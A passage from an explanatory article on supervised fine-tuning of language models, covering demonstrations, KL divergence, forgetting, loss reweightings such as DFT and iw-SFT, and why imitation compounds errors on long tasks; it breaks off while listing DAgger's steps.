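# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations: how imitation works, why it misses execution errors, and when it overwrites capabilities

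## What is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and where is it used?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training a language model, after its initial training, on examples of the behaviour its developers want. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt with a response, and training raises the probability the model gives that response, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to pass skills from a large model to a small one, and to teach agents, which are models that act through software tools, the exact syntax those tools accept. A model trained this way can predict an expert's steps well and still fail when it has to continue from its own, and training on new examples can make it worse at things it could already do.

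### Models as policies

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write a response, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$, after the prompt $x$ and the earlier response tokens $y_{<t}$, is usually written $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.

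A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. For a chatbot this is just the response, but an agent's trajectory is longer. *NeoHorse-1* (2026), a report on training agents, counts the user's requests, the model's outputs and the results that tools return as part of it.

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting parameters and continues training on a smaller, more targeted set of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text, and its loss is the negative log-probability of the response's tokens. Here, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, even if an earlier stage had already made it an assistant. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, relate SFT to behaviour cloning, the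 older practice of training a controller to copy an expert's recorded actions without a reward signal.

### Where demonstrations come from

Human writers are the oldest source of demonstrations, and developers still use them. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model for personal devices, describes an SFT mixture of human and synthetic data. But expert trajectories are slow and expensive to collect by hand, especially for agents, and many demonstrations now come from a stronger model, called the teacher, while the model being trained is called the student. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA took mathematics and science answers from Kimi K3, proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro and competitive programming solutions from GLM-5.2. Meta used its own larger model, Muse Spark, and kept only trajectories whose reward exceeded a threshold.

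The choice of teacher seems to matter, though the evidence is weak. When NVIDIA used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the main reasoning teacher for an earlier model, reasoning scores leveled off after one pass through the data, but with Kimi K3 they kept rising over several passes. NVIDIA guesses that a smaller student takes longer to absorb Kimi K3's terser reasoning. The student model also changed, however, so the comparison can't show whether the teacher caused the difference.

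A model can also supply its own demonstrations. Developers sample many answers from it, discard those that fail a check and fine-tune on the rest, which is called rejection sampling. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes EvolveSearch, a search agent whose developers repeat this in rounds, each time training on the agent's best attempts. The paper also warns that errors can reinforce themselves from round to round if the check is weak.

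Dataset sizes vary enormously. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that used 1,000 carefully chosen pairs. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. In total, 27 billion tokens counted towards the loss.

### On-policy data and reinforcement learning

Suppose a chess student replays a grandmaster's games and tries to guess each move. She sees only positions that a grandmaster reached. In her own games, she soon reaches positions that no grandmaster would have allowed, and the games she studied don't show her how to play from there. The grandmaster's games are off-policy data for her because someone else's choices produced them, while her own games are on-policy data.

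Text is likewise on-policy if the student model has just sampled it, regardless of quality, so even an excellent answer from a teacher is off-policy for the student. SFT data are mostly off-policy. A model's own filtered answers start as on-policy data but become slightly less so with every update, because each update changes the model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on the student's own games. The model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts likelier. The reward is checkable when a program can compute it. In one of NVIDIA's programming environments for Nemotron 3.5, software compiles the model's solution and runs it against tests, and the attempt earns 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RL algorithm, turns such scores into training weights by comparing several attempts at the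 same prompt. Write $r_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The weight on attempt $i$ is then

$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. Groups are larger in practice. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses 16 attempts per prompt, and *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, uses 32 in its reasoning stage.

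Developers also want SFT partly because this method has two limits. When every attempt in a group fails, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. And a single score for a whole attempt gives the model little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that learns that "21" was the wrong answer, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. A demonstration, by contrast, supplies a target for every token. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, compares RL to learning chess only from a record of wins and losses, and adds that a model that only studies expert examples never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

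### Measuring how much a model has changed

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In words: draw outcomes from the first distribution, and average how much more probable, on a logarithmic scale, the first makes each outcome than the second does. As a formula,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and otherwise its value can depend on which comes first. Suppose a base model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and a fine-tuned model answers "yes" with probability 0.99. With the base model first, and using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. With the fine-tuned model first, it is 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. The first value is larger because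 the base model answers "no" half the time, while the fine-tuned model gives that answer a probability of only 0.01. In the second calculation, "no" has a weight of only 0.01, so the models' disagreement about it has little effect.

RL often includes a penalty built from this quantity. In the general form that Jiang and colleagues give, training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to it. Not every RL run explicitly constrains the model to stay near its starting point. Z.ai dropped the penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage to speed up improvement.

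KL divergence shows that behaviour has moved, and it leaves open whether anything useful went missing. For that, researchers compare benchmark scores. Forgetting on a benchmark is accuracy before training minus accuracy after it, for a capability that the training did not target. NVIDIA recorded a stark case: after a stage of training on software-engineering data, Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on RULER-1M, a test of work with million-token texts, dropped from 79.9 to 33.5. That is forgetting of 46.4 points. (A short further stage brought the score back to 81.0.)

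Four benchmarks recur in the research on forgetting:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- IFEval tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.
- GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic problems in words.
- MATH has problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions; MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset.

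Current models score high on all four. The pretrained Nemotron 3.5 Super, before any assistant training, reached 84.1% on MMLU and 91.7% on GSM8K, and Amazon's finished model reached 95.4% on IFEval. With scores this high, the benchmarks can show large losses but only small gains. Scores also depend on how the test is run. The same Nemotron model got 87.7% on one version of MATH and 81.6% on MATH-500, with different prompting and sampling. A six-point gap between two papers may therefore come from testing differences alone, and a drop is evidence of forgetting only if the model was tested before and after fine-tuning with the same set-up.

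Measuring forgetting also requires comparing a model with the checkpoint its training started from. Chang and colleagues did this for each stage after SFT, because every stage updates the same parameters and can undo earlier gains. Their first RL stage raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 90.8% to 88.0%, which is less than one of its 30 problems. They had no such comparison for the SFT stage, so they compared their SFT checkpoint with the official assistant built on the same base model. Their checkpoint scored 5.7 points lower on GPQA, but that shortfall is not forgetting, because SFT did not start from the official assistant.

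Outsiders often cannot make the comparison. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of factual accuracy after SFT, used OLMo 3 because its developers had published a checkpoint after each stage, whereas Qwen 3's post-SFT checkpoints were not available.

### SFT in the pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Post-training is everything that happens to a model between pretraining and release. Most published recipes put SFT at or near the start of post-training and RL later. Several now add on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates the trajectory and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses this method to merge more than ten specialist models into one.

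| Report | Order of post-training stages |
|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | SFT, then seven RL stages |
| *GLM-5* | SFT, three kinds of RL, on-policy distillation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Fine-tuning and GRPO for each specialist, on-policy distillation into one model |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Super only) | SFT, RL, on-policy distillation from specialists |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | SFT, on-policy distillation, RL |

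Developers disagree about what SFT is for when RL follows it. Shi and colleagues describe SFT for research agents as a "cold start", a warm-up that gives the model enough basic skill for RL to work on. Chang and colleagues reject the term "warm-up" and credit SFT with building broad capability and teaching response formats that an automatic checker can parse, leaving RL to refine the result. Their mathematics scores fit that view. Before RL, their SFT checkpoint scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.2% for the official assistant, and RL on reasoning did not improve that score.

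A much smaller model shows a similar split between the two stages. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B averaged 3.8% on the 2024 AIME as a base model, 12.9% after SFT, and 14.2% after SFT followed by GRPO. GRPO had a larger effect on formatting. SFT had lowered the share of well-formatted answers from 77.5% to 61.3%, and GRPO raised it to 85.4%. But SFT ran for 15,000 steps and GRPO for only 100, so we can't use these results to rank the two methods.

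The order of SFT and RL is not fixed either. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, ran SFT after RL to close gaps that their evaluations had found. They used 330 billion tokens for the largest model, more than many people would call fine-tuning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes alternating short SFT stages with RL. It reports that SFT added information but could pull the model away from its own distribution, so the developers averaged the parameters from before and after SFT to keep some of each. NVIDIA also warns that very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL.

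The second large use is distillation into smaller models. The developer collects a teacher model's reasoning traces and runs ordinary SFT on them, sometimes with no RL. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists open projects that did this with about 10,000 to more than a million examples. In specialised fields, the sets can be smaller. For *ScienceIDE* (2026), a project on scientific programming, researchers fine-tuned Qwen models, including two with only 4 and 9 billion parameters, on 4,567 segments of work by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They first checked that the teacher's numerical results were right.

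Agents need SFT because a tool call only works if a program can parse it, and demonstrations teach the required format directly. Each developer has its own format, and DeepSeek changed its own for V4 because the new one caused fewer errors. In the Amazon data, general agent examples made up 39.6% of the samples but only 14.2% of the training tokens. *NeoHorse-1* computes the loss only on what the assistant wrote, leaving the user's messages and tool results as context. Z.ai and Meta also exclude the agent's bad actions from the loss. GLM-5's training keeps those mistakes in the context, so the model can learn the correction that follows without learning to make the mistake.

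It is unclear whether tool-calling agents need RL after SFT, although the standard recipe includes both. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared the options in 54 settings where the test data came from a different collection than the training data. GRPO alone was the most accurate in 29, SFT alone in 19, and SFT followed by GRPO in only 6. However, the combined method had to split one training set between its two stages, a limitation that large developers do not face.

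### Three claims about forgetting

Because many pipelines use both SFT and RL, researchers have tried to explain how their effects on a model's existing abilities differ. One common claim is that SFT replaces capabilities while RL amplifies those already there. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) states the RL half of this claim in a chapter title, "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". RL can still damage existing skills. Z.ai's GLM-5 has a final distillation stage partly to recover skills that successive RL stages had weakened.

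Another claim is that SFT causes forgetting because its data are off-policy. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a version of this claim in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, writing that the mismatch between expert trajectories and the model's own distribution can degrade existing capabilities. But RL also differs from SFT in having a reward, negative weights on failures and sometimes a KL penalty, and any of these could be responsible for any difference in forgetting.

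The last claim is that small models forget more than large ones. The intuition is that fewer parameters leave less room for both old and new skills. This matters most for distillation, where the student is usually smaller than the teacher.

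## How does the training loss turn demonstrations into behaviour?

Each of these claims assumes something about what the SFT loss does to a model. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response $y^*$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

The cross-entropy loss is zero when the model gives every demonstrated token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any one of those probabilities approaches zero.

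### One training step

A chat template first formats the conversation as a single text, with special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert warns that even a small mismatch between the template and the tokeniser can break training.

A mask then assigns each token a 1 if it counts towards the loss and a 0 if it doesn't. The prompt and any tool outputs get zeros and serve only as context. In a conversation with several assistant turns, the developer can include all of them in the loss or only the last.

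The model then processes the whole sequence in one pass and produces, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Each prediction can use only the tokens before it, which always come from the demonstration. If the model assigns a high probability to a wrong word at the fifth position, its prediction for the sixth still uses the correct fifth word. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training efficient because the correct text is known in advance and the hardware can compute all the predictions at once. It also means that the loss never measures predictions that follow text the model generated itself.

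Finally, the software averages the loss over a batch of examples and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Lambert gives 256 sequences as a typical batch for SFT, compared with 1,024 to 2,048 for pretraining, and says SFT uses a much lower learning rate. The averaging method affects what the model learns. In the version given in *Forgetting* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), every response token has equal weight, so a long response counts for more than a short one. The general agent examples in Amazon's Rufus-Air data are numerous but contain few training tokens each, so under this method they would have much less influence than you would expect from their number.

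### An example with three tokens

Suppose only three tokens are possible at some position. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third token. The loss at this position is −ln 0.1, or 2.30.

A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the demonstrated token's entry. In this example, the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). A step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the logits, which changes the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32 and lowers the loss to 1.12.

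The second token became slightly more likely, although the demonstration didn't contain it. The step lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to its probability, so the first token's logit fell far more than the second's, and some of the first token's probability moved to the second. The gradient doesn't depend on how bad a wrong token is. It would be the same if the first token were a harmless synonym and the second a command that deletes the user's files.

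Real training changes logits only indirectly, by updating parameters that every context shares. An update that makes a token more likely after one prompt also shifts predictions after other prompts, including those unrelated to the demonstrations. This sharing allows SFT to generalise, but can also cause it to damage earlier capabilities.

### What the loss aims at

A single demonstration pulls the model towards a single response. Over many demonstrations, the target is a distribution. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the demonstrator, human or machine, responds to $x$ with $y$. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ inside the expected loss gives

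$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right]}_{\text{entropy of the demonstrator}} + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The entropy term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence, in which the demonstrator's distribution comes first. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this equivalence to argue that the limits of SFT come from the distribution the demonstrations are drawn from. The loss is computed the same way whether the demonstrations came from a person, a search procedure or a stronger model.

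The entropy also sets a floor on the loss. If demonstrators continue some prefix with one word two-thirds of the time and with another word one-third of the time, no model can get the average loss there below 0.64. A model that reaches this floor reproduces the two-to-one split, even if the less common word is a mistake. Most datasets have only one response per prompt, so the floor on the training data is zero, because a large enough model can memorise every response. We therefore can't tell from low training loss alone whether a model has memorised the responses or learned how the demonstrator behaves.

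The divergence over whole responses is also a sum of divergences over single tokens, each averaged over prefixes that the demonstrator produced. The model's behaviour after any other prefix does not affect the expected loss.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Training by expected reward looks quite different. If the model samples a response $y$ and receives reward $r(x,y)$, the gradient of its expected reward, called the policy gradient, is

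$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient in this form. Imagine sampling responses from the model and keeping only those that match the demonstration $y^*$ exactly. A match occurs with probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, so dividing each match by that probability recovers the contribution that SFT gives the demonstration directly:

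$$-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

So SFT is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for copying the demonstration and 0 for anything else, weighted by one over the probability the model assigns to the demonstration. For a single token, this weight is 10 if the token has probability 0.1 and about 1.4 if it has probability 0.7. In the three-token example, RL with the same copying reward would raise the demonstrated token's logit by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average, while SFT raises it by 0.9.

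Wu and colleagues argue that this weight makes gradients excessively large and training unstable when the model gives a demonstration very low probability, which seems too strong. SFT never draws the samples in the formula, so their variance doesn't affect it, and the push on a demonstrated token's logit is 1 minus its probability, which can't exceed 1. The push is largest for the least likely tokens, but it is only slightly larger for a token with probability 0.001 than for one with probability 0.1. It matters more whether those unlikely tokens are worth learning. Some convey something the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't, while others are typing errors or arbitrary choices of phrase.

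### Dynamic fine-tuning and its tests

Wu and colleagues' method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the extra weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. DFT treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. In the three-token example, one step of size 1 raises the third token's probability from 0.10 to only 0.11, compared with 0.32 under SFT. The pull on a token with probability $p$ becomes $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.5 and small near 0 and 1. In effect, DFT maximises the average probability of the demonstrated tokens instead of their average log-probability, so it does little to raise tokens that the model assigns very low probability.

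To test it, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. DFT beat SFT on all five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 1.0% before training, 6.3% after SFT and 11.0% after DFT. SFT sometimes lowered accuracy. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 15.9% to 12.6% after SFT but rose to 27.1% after DFT. DFT also beat SFT on code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62.2% of the HumanEval programming problems before training, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

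SFT raised probabilities across the training text, mostly for the least likely tokens, while DFT pushed the probabilities of many tokens towards very high or very low values. The tokens DFT left least likely were mainly punctuation and connecting words. Some of DFT's gain in mathematics may come from these more concentrated probabilities rather than from better reasoning. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model with more concentrated probabilities would make fewer random slips in a long solution.

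They also found that SFT improved performance on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, while DFT reduced it. They attribute this to DFT reinforcing outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar drop on medical questions, but only with a small training set.

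| Task, base model and training set | Base | SFT | DFT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 100,000 examples | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 examples | 12.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Medicine, Llama 2 7B, 10,000 examples | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | Zhu and colleagues |
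| Medicine, Llama 2 7B, 100,000 examples | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | Zhu and colleagues |

Zhu and colleagues blame a feedback loop. DFT gives the most weight to examples the model already assigns high probability, and training on them raises their probability and therefore their weight. The model then learns from less and less of the data and drifts from the base model. To counter this, they add a small KL penalty for that drift. With 10,000 medical examples, the penalty raised DFT's score from 29.2 to 42.0. Ordinary SFT with a KL penalty scored only 31.0, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement. In mathematics, the penalty made little difference with 10,000 or 30,000 examples, but with 100,000 it raised DFT's average from 26.0 to 30.5.

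The mathematics and medical rows from Zhu and colleagues come from different base models, one of which, Llama 2, is much weaker, so they don't show that DFT suits reasoning and SFT suits facts. The broadest comparison suggests that the best loss depends on the base model's prior ability in the domain. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a family of losses, including one equivalent to DFT, on 8 models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. Losses that give less weight to unlikely tokens did best where the base model was already strong, the ordinary log loss did best where it was weak, and no loss was consistently best in between.

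This helps explain the failure on Natural Questions. If the model doesn't know a fact, the token that states it will have low probability, and DFT will mostly ignore that token. Wu and colleagues' Llama results are harder to explain this way, because a model that scores 1% on mathematics doesn't seem strong. The model may already have given reasonable probabilities to most steps of a solution but failed to put them together, though a benchmark score can't show that.

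Researchers have proposed many other weightings since DFT, and some prioritise opposite kinds of token. Yu and colleagues describe one method that computes the loss only on likely tokens and another that keeps the tokens with the highest loss. They point out that probability alone can't separate a hard reasoning step from noise, so some newer methods also use entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. One of these, RankTuner, gives extra weight to an unlikely token when the model strongly predicted something else, on the theory that the token corrects a definite error.

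### Filtering the demonstrations

Developers can also change the target directly, by choosing which demonstrations to keep. Suppose a source produces response $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and a check gives $R(x,y) = 1$ to correct responses and 0 to the rest. Training on the responses that pass replaces $p$ with

$$p^+(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,R(x,y')}.$$

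Incorrect responses now have a target probability of zero. The correct ones keep their relative frequencies, so if the source produced a clumsy solution three times as often as an elegant one, the ideal student will too. Checking only the final answer also lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. The mix of prompts can shift as well, because questions that the source nearly always gets wrong leave few or no demonstrations.

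Filtering can still help a good deal. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of 100,000 questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these raised the model's mathematics average to 24.0%, compared with 18.0% for SFT on the published solutions. DFT on the same answers reached 35.4%, above the 32.0% of their GRPO run. The filtered set was also larger and in the model's own style, so correctness may not explain the improvement.

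Curation involves more than checking that answers are correct. According to Lambert, developers find evaluations on which the model lags and collect data for those skills. In parallel, they try removing existing data to see what the model doesn't need. This work changes which prompts the model sees as well as which answers. Curated datasets can still be large, as the Tülu 3 set had about 300 million tokens, and about a year later the reasoning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion.

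When demonstrations have graded scores, developers can train more on the better ones instead of only accepting or rejecting each one. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated robot that does kitchen tasks. The robot scored 45.6 when they fine-tuned it on a small set of the best available trajectories, and 58.2 when they sampled the better trajectories more often. With three runs per method and standard deviations of 6 to 9 points, this is only moderate evidence that the change in sampling helped.

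### Recovering information from the discarded failures

Qin and Springenberg also show what a pass-or-fail filter loses. In their example, a player chooses between a left lever that pays 1 half the time and a right lever that always pays 1. If the player pulls levers at random, right appears twice as often as left among the successes. SFT on those successes gives a policy that pulls right two-thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, while always pulling right would earn 1. The filter removes the failures, which would have shown that only the left lever ever fails.

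The example illustrates a general relation. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the policy that produced the data and $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward of the model in training. Then, because $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for every positive number $u$,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

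Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on filtered data. So SFT on successes raises a lower bound on expected reward, which is one reason it works. But the two sides are equal only while the model behaves like the source of the data. As training moves the model away from that behaviour, the bound loosens, and raising it no longer guarantees a higher reward.

Qin and Springenberg propose importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) as a remedy. It multiplies each demonstration's loss by $q(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the source of the demonstrations. A demonstration gains weight when the model comes to assign it a higher probability than the source did. In the lever example, the model trained this way ends up always pulling right. The weights can grow very large, so Qin and Springenberg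 limit them to a fixed range.

The correction depends on knowing how the source behaved. Suppose the person who recorded the data pulled left 80% of the time. The successes would then favour left by two to one, because left was tried so often. With the correct value of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the weights offset this imbalance and the policy still learns to pull right. If the developer wrongly assumed that the source pulled both levers equally often, the weights would instead amplify the imbalance until the policy always pulled left, the worse choice.

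Language-model developers often face this problem, because the teacher may be a closed model whose probabilities they can't see. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, using the student's starting checkpoint as a stand-in for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The resulting model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 56.7% for an earlier SFT model, and 64.1% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 60.6%. The AIME gap is three problems out of 30. The theory doesn't guarantee any gain with a stand-in reference, so the case for iw-SFT in language models depends on experiments like this one.

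Later comparisons are mixed for both methods. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 paper that proposes a rival method, reports that iw-SFT scored 17.6% on the 2024 AIME and DFT scored 10.7%, compared with 11.3% for the base model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, iw-SFT scored 43.9% and DFT 47.3%, down from the base model's 73.9%. So neither weighting reliably protects skills outside the training data.

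*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SFT, iw-SFT and DFT on three models. With all three, DFT scored lowest on GPQA and highest on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its TruthfulQA score was always within three points of the base model's. For one model, SFT lowered that score from 59.9% to 49.4%, while DFT lowered it only to 57.3%. This suggests that DFT changed these models less, which helped on TruthfulQA and hurt on GPQA, though in Zhu and colleagues' medical runs DFT moved far from the base model. The results for iw-SFT had no clear pattern. On GPQA, it beat SFT by six points with one model and lost by more than three with another.

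### What demonstrations cannot supply

None of these weightings adds information about actions missing from the data. A demonstration identifies one acceptable token at each position, but it doesn't show which alternatives would also have been fine and which would have been disastrous. Cross-entropy lowers the scores of all the alternatives by the same rule. RL can provide some of the missing information because failed attempts get a negative weight.

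When a bad response has a negative weight, the model can keep improving its score indefinitely by making that response less likely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. This can wreck its other predictions. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes dropping the failures, which amounts to SFT on the successes, as a simple way to avoid this. However, the model then stays closer to the source of its data, so it can make less progress before it needs fresh samples.

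Taheri and colleagues try to get a negative signal from the demonstrations. They briefly train a copy of the model on part of the data and see which tokens become easier to predict. They apply the ordinary loss to the 70% to 80% that improve most and gradually reverse it on the rest, so that the model learns to avoid those tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this scored 4.2 points higher than ignoring the rejected tokens and 8.3 points higher than training on everything. But a token that is hard to learn isn't necessarily wrong, and performance suffered when they set the cutoff at tokens that had become harder to predict. The method also applies only to tokens that a demonstrator wrote, so it gives no evidence about the mistakes the model itself would make.

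The loss also provides no direct training on situations missing from the demonstrations. As Li and Liu note, if the demonstrations contain no positive evidence for a behaviour, the loss gives the model no way to discover it. Suppose an agent mistypes a file name and gets an error message. If no demonstration includes such an error, no term in the loss covers what to do next, and the agent has to rely on whatever it learned elsewhere. Strict filtering can make this worse, because a developer who removes every trajectory containing a mistake also removes the recoveries. For GLM-5, Z.ai preserves some of these recoveries by keeping the mistakes in the context but excluding them from the loss. But these are recoveries from another model's mistakes, and over a long task the student's own early errors can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers.

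## Why can a model with low training loss still fail at long tasks?

Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps, and each step goes wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 go right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If the agent repairs each error at once, it gets one step wrong on average. If it never recovers from its first error, every later step is wrong too, and the average rises to about 37.

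The expected number of wrong steps also grows faster with task length when the agent can't recover from a mistake. Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 doubles the expected number from 0.1 to 0.2 if the agent can recover, but nearly quadruples it from 0.53 to 1.97 if it can't.

The training loss doesn't distinguish these agents, because teacher forcing restores the correct prefix after every step. Statisticians call it covariate shift when a model's inputs in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. An imitator's own actions cause this shift, so low imitation error doesn't guarantee success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to camera images that no demonstration contains.

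### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this arithmetic. Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ is in control. The expert $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in the same state. (For a language model, the state is the text so far.) Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

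$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

To see why, suppose the expert performs the task and we record which action the learner would have picked at each state. The expected number of disagreements over the task is $T\varepsilon$, so the probability of at least one is at most $T\varepsilon$. A learner in control would have passed through the same states until the first disagreement, so the probability that it has left the expert's path by any step is also at most $T\varepsilon$. Each step off the path costs at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert, so the expected extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $T \times T\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect.

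For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100 wrong steps, which is no information at all. The agent that never recovers gets only 37 wrong. The bound is useful for its rate of growth, and that growth can really happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that is very close to next-token prediction. A model predicts each output from the previous one, using the correct previous output in training and its own in use. With error rate $\varepsilon$ in training, the expected number of mistakes in use is

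$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

That comes to about 29 mistakes for our 100 steps. The total is below 37 because the formula applies to a yes-or-no output that the model copies from step to step, so a second slip cancels the first.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

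1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
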